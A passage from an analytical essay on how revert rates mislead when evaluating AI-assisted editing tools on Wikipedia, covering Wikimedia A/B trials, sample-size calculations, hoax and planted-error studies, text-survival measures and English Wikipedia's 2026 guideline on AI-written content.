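On mobile, people published 47 fewer edits with the prompt. Even if patrollers would have reverted all 47, adding them back gives 278 reverts in 741 edits, or 37.5%, still well below the 43.6% without the prompt. So abandoned edits cannot explain the whole improvement.

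On desktop, the missing edits could explain the whole drop in reverts. Per 1,000 attempts, people published 64 fewer edits and patrollers reverted 36 fewer. If patrollers would have reverted 36 of the 64 missing edits, a little over half, the drop could have happened without the prompt improving any edits. That share is more than twice the usual revert rate, but people who give up when asked for a source are unlikely to be typical. The number of standing edits per 1,000 attempts also fell, from 710 to 682, while the revert rate improved.

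The fall in reverts could be due to chance under the most cautious of the Foundation's statistical models, although simpler comparisons favoured the prompt. The difference between the groups also shrank when the analyst controlled for whether an edit included a new source. This suggests the prompt may have worked by getting people to add sources, since volunteers are much less likely to revert sourced text.

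Evaluators can avoid the problem with abandoned edits by choosing an outcome that can be measured for everyone in the trial, including people who publish nothing. In the 2021 Add a link trial, there were 378 standing article edits per 1,000 newcomers in the first two weeks with the tool and 319 without it. Constructive activation, also measured across all newcomers, was 24.2% with the tool and 20.7% without it. Neither figure can improve merely because people give up. But a tool can raise both by producing many trivial edits, so they should accompany the revert rate, not replace it.

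### Comparing what people were assigned with what they saw

In the Reference Check trial, the prompt's measured effect on mobile sourcing depended heavily on which edits were counted. Among standing edits that triggered the prompt, or would have, the share with a new source rose from 2.8% to 48.9%, making it 17.5 times as high. Among all new text in each group, whether or not the prompt appeared, the share rose from 22.0% to 47.8%, making it 2.2 times as high.

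The difference comes from people who add a source without being asked. The first comparison leaves them out because the software has no reason to prompt them, while the second includes everyone. The control group in the first comparison is almost entirely people who were about to publish without a source, and very few of them changed their minds unprompted.

A colleague asked the Wikimedia Foundation's analyst whether mobile edits in the test group were 17.5 times as likely to include a source and not be reverted. The analyst said that figure applied only to edits that had triggered the prompt. The correct figure for the groups as a whole was 2.2.

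Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by assigned group, regardless of what they saw or did. It preserves the random assignment and estimates the effect of switching a tool on for a whole wiki, but a rarely used tool hardly changes the average.

Tone Check uses a machine-learning model to look for promotional language in new text, and asks the person adding it to reconsider the wording. The Wikimedia Foundation began testing it on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. According to the Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators*, after two weeks the check had appeared in only 125 of the test group's 1,377 published additions of new text, or 9%. For edits that triggered it, the revert rate was 5.3% lower than in the control group on desktop and 19% lower on mobile. The revert rate for all new text didn't change significantly, which isn't surprising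 because a 19% fall in 9% of edits lowers the overall rate by less than 2%.

Comparing only edits that trigger a tool with those that would have triggered it is reasonable, as long as the software identifies both in the same way before anyone sees a prompt. Grouping people by how they responded is much riskier, because people who accept advice about tone are probably more careful in other ways, and the equally careful people in the control group can't be identified. In the same two weeks, edits whose authors saw Tone Check and revised the text had about half the revert rate of comparable control edits. But over half of the published edits that triggered Tone Check included at least one prompt that the author dismissed.

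The *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, which covers an earlier trial on 11 Wikipedias in 2024, shows how badly this kind of grouping can mislead:

| Eligible edits | Reverted, no prompt | Reverted, prompt |
|---|---|---|
| With a new source | 60 of 624 (9.6%) | 483 of 3,269 (14.8%) |
| Without a new source | 2,260 of 8,454 (26.7%) | 1,451 of 4,986 (29.1%) |
| All | 2,320 of 9,078 (25.6%) | 1,934 of 8,255 (23.4%) |

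The overall revert rate fell with the prompt, even though the rates for sourced and unsourced edits both rose. The likely reason is that many people added a source only because the software asked. Their edits were probably weaker than those of people who add sources unprompted and better than those of people who refuse, so moving them from the unsourced row to the sourced row raised the revert rate in both. Only the bottom row compares similar groups, and even there the test group has 823 fewer published edits.

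### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

Before the Tone Check trial, the Foundation's staff wrote down what they would do in five situations. The table below condenses the plan in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*:

| Result | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Completion falls by 20% or more | Pause expansion; limit the number of prompts or redesign them |
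| Reverts or blocked users increase | Pause expansion; look for patterns of abuse |
| More edits are free of biased language and stand | Expand |
| More edits are free of biased language, but reverts increase | Pause expansion; check the detector and read the reverted edits |
| Biased language does not decrease, and the check does not disrupt editing | Pause expansion; find out why it had no effect |

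The fourth row is the most instructive because the tool works as its designers intended, yet the edits are still reverted more often. One explanation in the plan is that the detector may be missing some biased language. But a neutrally worded sentence can also be false or unsourced, and people who have just focused on tone may not check for other problems. The revert rate alone can't show which explanation is right, so under the plan, staff would read the reverted edits.

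The increase could also be harmless if "reverts increase" refers only to edits free of biased language. As in the Reference Check table, edits may have moved from one group to another. Once weak edits lose their promotional words, they join the neutral group and raise its revert rate. The 2024 Reference Check trial would have looked like a failure by that standard, because reverts of sourced edits rose by half. Evaluators should therefore look first at the revert rate for all eligible edits.

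The opposite mistake is also possible, because reverts might fall while promotional language stays just as common, for instance if the prompt drives away vandals. The Wikimedia Foundation recognised that without a separate way to detect biased language, it could conclude only that edits had become more or less likely to be reverted. The table therefore needs both measures.

The last row is stricter than its counterpart for Reference Check. If a check had no effect but didn't disrupt editing, the Foundation planned to expand Reference Check but pause Tone Check. The stricter rule seems better, since a prompt with no effect still takes up some of a newcomer's time. However, the Tone Check plan sets a threshold for the fall in completion but none for a rise in reverts, so random variation in reverts could be enough to trigger a pause.

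The Wikimedia Foundation had made wider release of Tone Check conditional on the trial, according to its *Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis*. It then planned to turn the check on for newer editors at the three wikis in the week of 23 March 2026, according to its draft announcement. The Foundation's task list shows that release as complete and a release to all wikis as still open.

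### How many edits a trial needs

With few edits, chance can easily produce or hide a difference in revert rates. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a tool's revert rate is 1% or 2%. These rates are realistic for small suggestions, since editors reverted just under 1% in the short-description pilot.

Evaluators first have to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that, if the tools are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that, if the revert rates really are 1% and 2%, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of edits in each group is:

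*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two revert rates. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 edits per group. Even then, the evaluators would expect only about 23 reverts in one group and 46 in the other. With 200 edits per group, they would expect two and four, and one patroller making a few extra reverts could change which group has more.

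The size of the difference has the most effect on how many edits are needed, because the formula squares it. Detecting a drop from 43.6% to 33.3%, the mobile result in the Reference Check trial, takes about 350 edits per group. Detecting the desktop drop from 24.5% to 22.1% takes about 4,900. The interim Tone Check figures are based on 125 edits, at most a few dozen of them on mobile, so the 19% fall on mobile could easily be chance. The Foundation's analyst said at the time that many of the findings needed more data.

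The formula also assumes that every edit is independent, but one confused newcomer may make the same mistake ten times, and one patroller may revert all ten. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of edits per person and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's edits. With three edits per person and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.6, and the trial needs about 3,700 edits per group instead of 2,300. The correction grows quickly when a few people make most of the edits. Measuring one outcome per newcomer, such as constructive activation, avoids the problem.

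### Revise Tone and claims of no harm

The Wikimedia Foundation had to run its trial of Revise Tone, which sends newcomers to promotional sentences already in articles, twice. It split newcomers equally between the existing tasks and a set that included Revise Tone. In the first version, the software listed Revise Tone first for the treatment group, so these newcomers saw fewer Add a link tasks. Add a link is the easiest task, so that alone could have reduced their successful first edits. The Foundation's *Update and Restart Revise Tone Experiment* explains that in March 2026 staff restored the normal task order and offered the treatment group Revise Tone and Add a link, while the control group had Copyedit and Add a link. Copyedit is an older task in which newcomers look for language errors themselves.

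Random assignment worked properly in the first version, but the groups differed in two ways at once, so nobody could separate the effect of the new task from the effect of hiding an easy one. The corrected version still estimates the effect of a replacement, with Revise Tone taking the place of Copyedit. It hardly involves newcomers who would have written a paragraph without any task.

The second trial ran on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, where half of users had access to the task from 31 March. The task completion rate was 38.7% higher than with Copyedit, with "no decrease in edit quality", according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. The trial ended on 9 July, and the Foundation then gave everyone on the four wikis access to the task.

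The gain in completion is large, but the statement about quality is hard to assess. The announcement includes no revert rate, and the earlier task on restarting the trial describes the rate only as "quite low". Also, finding no significant decrease in quality doesn't show that quality stayed the same. Suppose each group had 1,000 edits and editors reverted 10% of both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points, so the data would still be compatible with a rise in the true revert rate from 10% to 12%. Before a trial, evaluators should state the largest increase they could accept, and claim "no harm" only if the whole interval lies below it.

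Staff also published the results as soon as they reached statistical significance. Stopping then makes a false positive more likely, because each look at the data is another chance for a fluke. With a 5% significance level and five looks, the risk of at least one false positive is about 14%, unless the statistical method allows for repeated checks. Chance seems unlikely to explain all of a 38.7% gain, though early stopping tends to exaggerate effects. The data may also be enough to show a large gain in completion but too few to detect a modest rise in reverts.

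### What the comparison costs volunteers

A lower revert rate can still mean more work for patrollers. Suppose a tool reduces the revert rate from 25% to 20% but doubles the number of edits from 1,000 to 2,000. Patrollers then have twice as many edits to check and make 400 reverts instead of 250. Evaluators should therefore report edits and reverts per 1,000 newcomers in each group, as well as the revert rate.

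Reverts also discourage people from editing, especially newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues compared 200,000 reverted edits with 200,000 unreverted ones, each by a different registered editor, leaving out vandalism and self-reverts. They followed the editors' activity from the week before the edit to four weeks after. In their statistical model, a revert roughly halved the odds that an editor would carry on, though the effect was weaker for longer-standing editors. Reverted editors who stayed did better work afterwards, and the researchers judged that Wikipedia gained more good work from reverts than it lost. The exception that worried them most was when a much more experienced editor reverted a newcomer's work.

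When a patroller reverts a newcomer who accepted a bad AI suggestion, the newcomer takes the blame for the model's mistake despite having followed the instructions. The study linking reverts to editors leaving was observational, so editors who attract reverts may have been more likely to leave anyway. Still, a trial that only counts reverts leaves out some of the harm, so it is worth also comparing how many newcomers in each group return after being reverted.

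Volunteers do the checking, so they have a strong claim to decide whether a trial or launch goes ahead. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Add a link (Structured task)*, the Foundation discusses the Add a link tool with editors on large wikis first and lets them decide how and when to proceed. English Wikipedia's rollout had been moving in steps of 5% to avoid overloading patrollers. The Foundation also made changes that editors had asked for. Its *Share experiment results for enwiki "Add a Link" experiment & rollout communication* lists a setting that limits the tool to new editors and a rule that stops it from suggesting links to countries.

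Openness makes the revert rate a less reliable measure, because public tags can influence how patrollers judge an edit. Before the Tone Check trial, the Wikimedia Foundation planned to tell volunteers how long it would last, how staff had trained the model, and how to find the affected edits by their tags. Hiding the tags would make the experiment better, but it would also mean experimenting, without their knowledge, on the patrollers whose judgement the revert rate depends on.

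## Errors that nobody reverts

A revert rate depends both on how often a tool's edits are faulty and on what other editors do about the faults. A simple model separates the two:

revert rate = *e* × *d* × *v* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

- *e* is the share of published edits that are faulty.
- *d* is the chance that another editor notices a fault before the observation window ends.
- *v* is the chance that an editor who notices a fault reverts the edit instead of repairing it.
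- *f* is the chance that an editor reverts a sound edit.

Suppose *v* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.01 for both of two tools. One suggests edits to busy pages, where 10% of its edits are faulty and other editors notice 80% of the faults. The other suggests edits to quiet pages, where 20% of its edits are faulty and other editors notice 20% of the faults.

| Per 1,000 edits | Busy pages | Quiet pages |
|---|---|---|
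| Faulty edits | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty, noticed and reverted | 56 | 28 |
| Faulty, noticed and repaired | 24 | 12 |
| Faulty and not noticed | 20 | 160 |
| Sound but reverted | 9 | 8 |
| Revert rate | 6.5% | 3.6% |

The tool with twice as many errors has little more than half the other tool's revert rate, and it leaves 172 missed errors per 1,000 edits, compared with 44. Missed errors are faulty edits that nobody has reverted, including those that somebody has repaired in another way. Readers can still see 160 of the 172 errors on the quiet pages and 20 of the 44 on the busy ones.

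Rearranging the equation gives *e* = (revert rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* × *v* − *f*). The revert rate alone doesn't determine *d*, *v* or *f*, so a later section estimates *e* directly from a random audit.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because a tool can lower *d*, for instance by sending newcomers to quieter pages or replacing obvious faults with subtle ones. The revert rate then falls even if the edits are no better.

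### What graders found in the Descartes pilot

Short descriptions are a good place to study *v*, because retyping a phrase takes hardly longer than undoing it. Šakota and colleagues published their report on the Descartes pilot in January 2026, but the Wikimedia Foundation had already switched the feature off when it planned the analysis, and a first draft of the findings was due on 6 June 2023. The model dates from 2022, so its error rate is a poor guide to current language models, but the way editors deal with mediocre suggestions has probably changed less.

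The experiment ran in Wikipedia's Android app for about a month and a half. The app offered suggestions to 375 editors on 3,968 articles, and 256 of those editors published the 2,125 machine-written descriptions. The team took some precautions that would have reduced *e*. Editors needed at least three earlier edits to take part and at least 50 to see suggestions for biographies of living people, and staff monitored the accepted suggestions in case they had to stop the experiment early.

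The editors who agreed to more detailed logging accepted 895 suggestions unchanged, accepted 552 with changes, and rejected 2,363. The rejections include cases in which the editors never opened the suggestions.

Volunteers in 12 languages then graded a sample of descriptions and said whether they would revert or rewrite each one:

| How the editor wrote the description | Graders would revert | Graders would rewrite |
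|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggestion | 2.3% | 25.0% |
| Could see suggestions but wrote their own | 5.7% | 38.4% |
| Had no suggestions | 15.0% | 25.8% |

If the graders' percentages held for all 2,125 published suggestions, about 49 deserved a revert and about 530 needed a rewrite. Other editors reverted 20, so they may have removed fewer than half of even the worst descriptions by the end of the experiment. The comparison is rough, partly because the feature was also available in seven languages that had no graders.

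The graders looked at every description in their sample, so *d* was effectively 1, and their answers give an idea of *v*. Assuming that they chose either "revert" or "rewrite" for each description, they found fault with 27.3% of the accepted suggestions and would have reverted only about one in twelve of those. They found fault with 40.8% of the descriptions people wrote without suggestions and would have reverted more than one in three of those. The faulty machine-written descriptions were apparently more often good enough to be worth fixing.

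This difference in *v* greatly affects a comparison based on reverts. The graders would have reverted human descriptions 6.5 times as often as accepted suggestions, but they found fault with the human descriptions only 1.5 times as often.

Even the figure of 1.5 times favors the model, because the top row leaves out editors who turned a suggestion down. A fairer comparison would combine the top two rows, since both come from people who were offered suggestions. The report doesn't give the number of descriptions in each row, but the combined share that graders would revert must lie between 2.3% and 5.7%, well below the 15.0% for people without suggestions. The share they would rewrite must lie between 25.0% and 38.4%, so it could easily be higher than the 25.8% for people without suggestions.

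If 38% of suggestions were accepted and 62% rejected, as in the logs, graders would have reverted about 4% of descriptions and rewritten about 33%. Nearly 38% would then have had some fault, compared with 41% without suggestions. On this estimate, offering suggestions mostly turned descriptions that graders would have reverted into ones they would have rewritten. In their analysis plan, the Foundation's staff had predicted a higher rewrite rate among people who saw suggestions.

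The pilot therefore gives fairly good evidence that few of the accepted suggestions were terrible, but it doesn't establish that they were better than what people write unaided. The average grades were almost the same, at 4.1 out of 5 for accepted suggestions and 4.2 for human descriptions. Perhaps a larger share of the human descriptions were excellent and a larger share were terrible.

The low overall number of reverts also didn't show how quality differed between languages. Accepted suggestions received an average grade of 4.7 in Russian, 2.8 in Arabic and 1.0, the lowest possible grade, in Gujarati. Few suggestions were available to grade in Arabic and Gujarati, but Šakota and colleagues recommended against enabling the feature in either language. Twenty reverts across all the languages were too few to support that recommendation.

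### Faults that appear only when someone opens the source

An editor can judge a short description by comparing it with the article, but a paragraph with footnotes takes far more work to check. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes what happened when people did this checking. Wiki Education teaches students and others to edit, and it brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors.

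Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, used Pangram, which detects AI-written text, to scan the 3,078 new articles its programmes had produced since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources.

Only 7% of the 178 articles had invented references, the problem reviewers had expected to find. More than two-thirds, or at least 119, failed verification because plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

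A sentence that fails verification may still be true, so the figure isn't a rate of false statements. People misreport their sources too, and Wiki Education did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had passed as human. Still, the figure shows that the articles followed Wikipedia's rules very poorly, and a patroller reading the diffs would have had little reason to suspect a problem. According to Wiki Education, most of the edits its staff ended up reverting had seemed acceptable on a cursory review.

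At a panel in September 2026, Ross explained why such text gets past people. Editors have traditionally judged newcomers partly by whether their writing is coherent and shows familiarity with the subject, and AI now lets anyone produce such writing. Ross said that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail at tying a particular claim to a particular source (recounted in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). For this fault, *d* is roughly the chance that a reviewer opens the source and reads the right passage.

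Even when somebody noticed the problem, editors did not always agree on what to do. The staff moved some articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few lines and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors then cancelled several of the proposed deletions.

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them. Staff, instructors and sometimes the participants themselves reverted the flagged text. Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI-written text to articles that term, but only 5% did. Checking edits this way raises the revert rate of AI-written text even if the chatbots haven't changed, so someone who compared the rate before and after would probably conclude, wrongly, that the chatbots had become much worse.

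Wiki Education acknowledged in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) that it had no good way to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

### Planted errors

One way to measure detection is to insert errors deliberately. Every test edit is faulty, so *e* is 1, and the share that editors correct is a lower limit for *d*. The philosopher P.D. Magnus ran such a test in November and December 2007 and published the results in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008).

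Magnus added small false claims to articles about well-known and less well-known philosophers, including that Bertrand Russell had published a volume of poetry under the name Christian Bellows and that René Descartes had briefly been a Freemason. Nobody fixed either claim, according to the raw data in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*.

Editors corrected between a third and a half of the claims within 48 hours and marked some others as needing a citation, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008). The median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, counting only the claims that got a response. At least half of the claims were still uncorrected after 48 hours, so the median time to correction across all claims was at least 48 hours.

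Wikipedia did much better in an earlier test. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reported that Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted false claims, including one that Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that volunteers removed them all within three hours. One likely reason is that editors who catch one bad edit often check the same person's other edits. Magnus designed the later test so that one discovery would not expose the rest. Errors from a suggestion tool are more like Magnus's because they come from many accounts, although a shared change tag can help a patroller who suspects the tool.

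Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results". Both studies were small, and Magnus calls the original's methods crude. Articles on famous philosophers may also have more attentive readers than the average page.

Still, the range helps show how much a revert rate might leave out. If editors notice between a third and a half of a tool's faults within 48 hours, with *v* and *f* as before, a revert rate of 6% would mean that between 15% and 22% of the edits were faulty. Evaluators should not copy the method to get a better estimate for their own tool, at least without the volunteers' agreement, because it misleads readers and wastes the volunteers' time.

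### How long hoaxes last

Planted errors reveal little about what happens after the first two days. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) covers a longer period, using 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged and deleted as hoaxes. Trusted volunteers check new articles soon after creation, so the researchers measured how long each hoax lasted after that check.

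| Time since the check | Share of discovered hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |

About one in a hundred hoaxes lasted more than a year. Hoaxes that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Age itself doesn't protect a hoax, but volunteers quickly remove the clumsy ones, so those that remain are increasingly the ones that are hard to recognise or that few people read.

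If editors haven't noticed a fault in an AI-suggested edit after 48 hours, it is probably harder to notice than the average fault, so extending the observation window to 30 days may not help much. A sharp drop in reverts over that time is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain.

The table's percentages cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually discovered, so they don't show that volunteers catch 90% of all hoaxes within an hour. Nobody knows how many others there are. The researchers found some previously undiscovered ones by running a machine-learning classifier over Wikipedia's history.

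In a test of how well people recognise hoaxes by reading, raters saw one hoax and one genuine article side by side and had to choose the hoax without following links or searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that could also use the author's editing history and mentions of the subject in other articles was right 86% of the time. The raters tended to trust well-formatted articles, and surviving hoaxes were on average nearly twice as long as legitimate articles. AI can now produce long, well-formatted articles in seconds.

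Whole hoax articles are probably easier to catch than most faulty AI suggestions. Kumar and colleagues left false facts inside otherwise correct articles out of their study because Wikipedia has no way of tagging them. A wrong link or a misreported source is that kind of error, and edits to existing articles don't go through the check that new articles get.

### Old errors that AI has helped to find

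Each day for a month from 5 October 2025, Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in that day's featured article on English Wikipedia's main page. Featured articles have passed a review for accuracy, and only about 0.1% of articles have that status. Bayer confirmed at least one error in 28 of the 31 articles, and upheld 38 of the 56 errors that ChatGPT reported (Bayer, 2025, *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*).

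Bayer traced some of the errors back through the page history:

- An infobox gave a New York skyscraper 70 floors instead of 67, apparently because of vandalism in 2020.
- The article on the politician John Bullock Clark had the wrong end date for his term in the Confederate House of Representatives. The mistake had been there for almost 13 years, since an edit whose summary mentioned only formatting.
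- A snooker article said that a player had "required four snookers" in a frame. A week before the article reached the main page, somebody doing a copy edit had apparently misread "foul" as "four".

The snooker error is the closest to what might go wrong with an AI-suggested edit. Somebody introduced it while trying to improve the wording. The new sentence read well, and to spot the error, a reviewer would have needed to compare it carefully with the old one or know something about the match. The error remained throughout a week when the article was presumably getting extra attention.

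One error in an article with hundreds of statements is still a low error rate, and Bayer considered a few of the findings nitpicky. The experiment doesn't provide an estimate of *e* or *d*, but it shows that *d* is below 1 for small factual errors even on some of Wikipedia's most carefully reviewed pages.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700 individual facts from English Wikipedia and had an AI system called CLAIRE search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions in 23 of them. The researchers estimate that 3.3% of facts contradict something elsewhere on Wikipedia (99% confidence interval: 1.6% to 5.0%). They call this a lower limit because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

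A contradiction means that at least one of two statements is wrong, but not necessarily the one in the sample, so the share of false facts in this group could be smaller. But an error that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts isn't counted. In a separate set of inconsistencies that the researchers collected from important articles, more than half concerned numbers, and 42% of those were off by one. A patroller looking at a single diff has almost no chance of noticing that a date is one year off from the date on another page.

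Better tools can help editors find more errors. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice. If patrollers start using such a tool during a trial, the revert rate may rise for that reason alone, so evaluators should record when they started.

Some errors last for years because they depend on something outside Wikipedia. In *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026), editors had added just over half of these before the retraction, and another fifth afterwards without telling readers about it. The problematic citations remained for a median of 3.68 years. They were corrected faster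 where there were signs of human attention, but more slowly if other scientists had cited the paper often.

For an AI tool that suggests sources, the citations that matter are those added after the retraction, since the fault already existed when the editor published. A 48-hour window would miss nearly all such faults if they last even roughly as long. Citations added before the retraction were reasonable at the time and shouldn't count against the tool.

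### Measuring how much of the text survives

Revert data leaves out errors that editors repair without reverting the edit. But the page history contains the text of every later version, so evaluators can measure how much of an edit remains. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018) adapted earlier work to do this for the French and Turkish Wikipedias in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*

Let A be the text of the page before an edit, B the text just after it and C some later version. D(X, Y) is the Levenshtein distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The survival score is:

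score = ½ + [D(A, C) − D(B, C)] ÷ [2 × D(A, B)]

The score is 1 if the later version keeps the whole edit and 0 if it restores the earlier text. Changes elsewhere on the page usually don't affect the score, because they add the same amount to D(A, C) and D(B, C).

For example, suppose that an AI-suggested edit adds a sentence of 20 words. Counting words instead of characters keeps the numbers simple, and D(A, B) is then 20:

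| What happens next | D(A, C) | D(B, C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the sentence | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| A reviewer corrects a wrong year | 20 | 1 | 0.975 |
| A reviewer deletes 5 words | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| A reviewer replaces 15 words to improve the style | 20 | 15 | 0.625 |
| A reviewer reverts the edit | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Unlike the revert rate, the score reflects the repairs in the middle rows. But it measures how much text changed, not how serious the fault was, so correcting a false date barely lowers it, far less than polishing an accurate sentence does. Yardım and colleagues classed an edit as bad if its score was below 0.5, which makes the edit with the wrong year a good one. Evaluators who want to find repairs should read what the reviewer changed in every edit with a score below 1.

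The researchers averaged the score over the next 10 versions of the page, or over all of them if there were fewer. This reduces the effect of a brief vandalism episode, but it also gives late reverts less weight. If the eighth later edit reverts the AI-suggested edit, the first seven versions score 1 and the last three score 0. The average is 0.7, so the edit again counts as good.

Another measure, persistent token revisions, divides the text into words and pieces of markup, called tokens. For each token an edit added, it counts the later versions that still contain that token, usually up to seven, then adds up the counts. The score grows with length, so a long paragraph with bad citations that nobody touches will score far higher than a correct link. An edit that only removes text scores zero, so the measure is unsuitable for Revise Tone, where the best edit is often to delete a word like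 "legendary".

In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) used this measure alongside reverts and hand-grading. They compared edits to English Wikipedia made through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address and that Wikipedia tries to block, with edits by other groups, including people making their first edit from a registered account.

| Measure | Tor users | First-time editors |
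|---|---|---|
| Article edits reverted | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Mean persistent token revisions | 547 | 456 |
| Edits that graders judged not damaging | 70.1% | 64.6% |

The Tor users did worse when judged by reverts but better by the other two measures. The researchers describe reverts as a "very conservative measure" of low-quality editing, because editors can also remove text while making other changes. Part of the disagreement may also come from patrollers reverting sound edits by Tor users, which the next section covers. The graders would also have missed most of the citation faults that Wiki Education found, because they saw only the diff and did not consult outside sources.

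In the model, counting repairs as well as reverts removes the dependence on *v* but not on *d*. For the two invented tools, even a perfect count would give 80 corrected faults per 1,000 edits on the busy pages and 40 on the quiet pages, so the worse tool would still look better. Text measures also include many harmless changes, since editors reword sound sentences much more often than they revert them.

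If nobody edits a page again, the survival score can't be calculated because there is no later version to compare. Leaving these edits out skews the sample toward busier pages, where editors notice more faults. Giving them a score of 1 treats an edit that nobody may have read as perfect. Even when there are later edits, they are only weak evidence that someone read the earlier one. A bot creates a new version whenever it adds a category, and ten such edits would give a false sentence at the top of the page a perfect score.

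It is therefore better to report the edits in separate groups than to average them into one score. An evaluator can count the edits that other people reverted, the edits they altered, the unchanged edits on pages that people have since edited, and the unchanged edits on pages with no later human edits. For a tool that works mainly on obscure articles, the last group may well be the largest, and an evaluator cannot use reverts or text survival to work out how many edits in that group are wrong.

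## Reverts that do not mean the edit was wrong

Editors sometimes revert edits that contain no error. These reverts raise the revert rate, while missed errors lower it. The two effects can cancel out, so a tool with a true error rate of 6% may also have a revert rate of 6%, even if editors reverted mostly sound edits and kept most of the faulty ones.

Non-error reverts have four main causes, which leave different traces in the data:

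| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Objection to the edit's origin | Edit summaries that mention AI; a rise in reverts after a new rule on AI |
| Suspicion of the editor | Similar edits that stand when an experienced editor makes them |
| Disagreement over content | Several reverts back and forth; a discussion on the article's talk page |
| Collateral loss | One revert that removes several edits, often by different people |

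The reason for a revert doesn't show whether the edit was faulty. A patroller may remove a paragraph because a chatbot wrote it, without opening the sources. If the sources don't support the paragraph, the edit was faulty even though the patroller never found the fault. Evaluators therefore need to record the reason for the revert separately from the accuracy of the edit.

### English Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text

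On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Workload was one reason, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more reports to administrators were about LLMs and that editors were overwhelmed.

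*Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) reproduces the guideline's two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

The earlier guideline, dated 24 November 2025, said only that LLMs should not generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). An AI-written paragraph in an existing article was therefore outside that guideline in February 2026 but broke the new one in April. A patroller who removed the paragraph in April could cite the new guideline without checking any sources.

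Suppose a chatbot's users publish 1,000 paragraphs before the rule and 1,000 after it, and 200 in each batch are faulty. Reviewers revert half of the faulty paragraphs in each batch. Before the rule, they leave the sound paragraphs alone, so the revert rate is 10%. After the rule, they recognise a quarter of the 800 sound paragraphs as AI-written and revert those too. The revert rate rises to 30%, although the share of faulty paragraphs is the same.

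In practice, the paragraphs would probably change as well. People who follow the rules stop publishing AI text, and those who carry on may be less careful or may not know the rule exists. Some will stop mentioning AI in their edit summaries, so any count that relies on disclosure will miss their edits. Detection has also improved. English Wikipedia began using an automatic filter for possible AI text in December 2025, and since September 2026 its editing software has warned people who paste text with traces of a chatbot. An evaluator who sees more reverts after March 2026 can't attribute them to any one of these changes.

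The guideline most affects tools that write text. Descartes, which wrote whole short descriptions, would probably face more objections today than it did in its pilot. The guideline doesn't appear to cover Revise Tone, where newcomers write the new wording themselves, or Add a link, which adds no prose, though patrollers may have grown warier of any edit connected to AI.

Rules also differ between languages. German-language Wikipedia decided on a comprehensive AI ban with the support of almost two-thirds of participants, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. An AI-assisted translation that English Wikipedia allows may break the German rule. A translation tool could therefore have a higher revert rate in German even if its translations were equally good.

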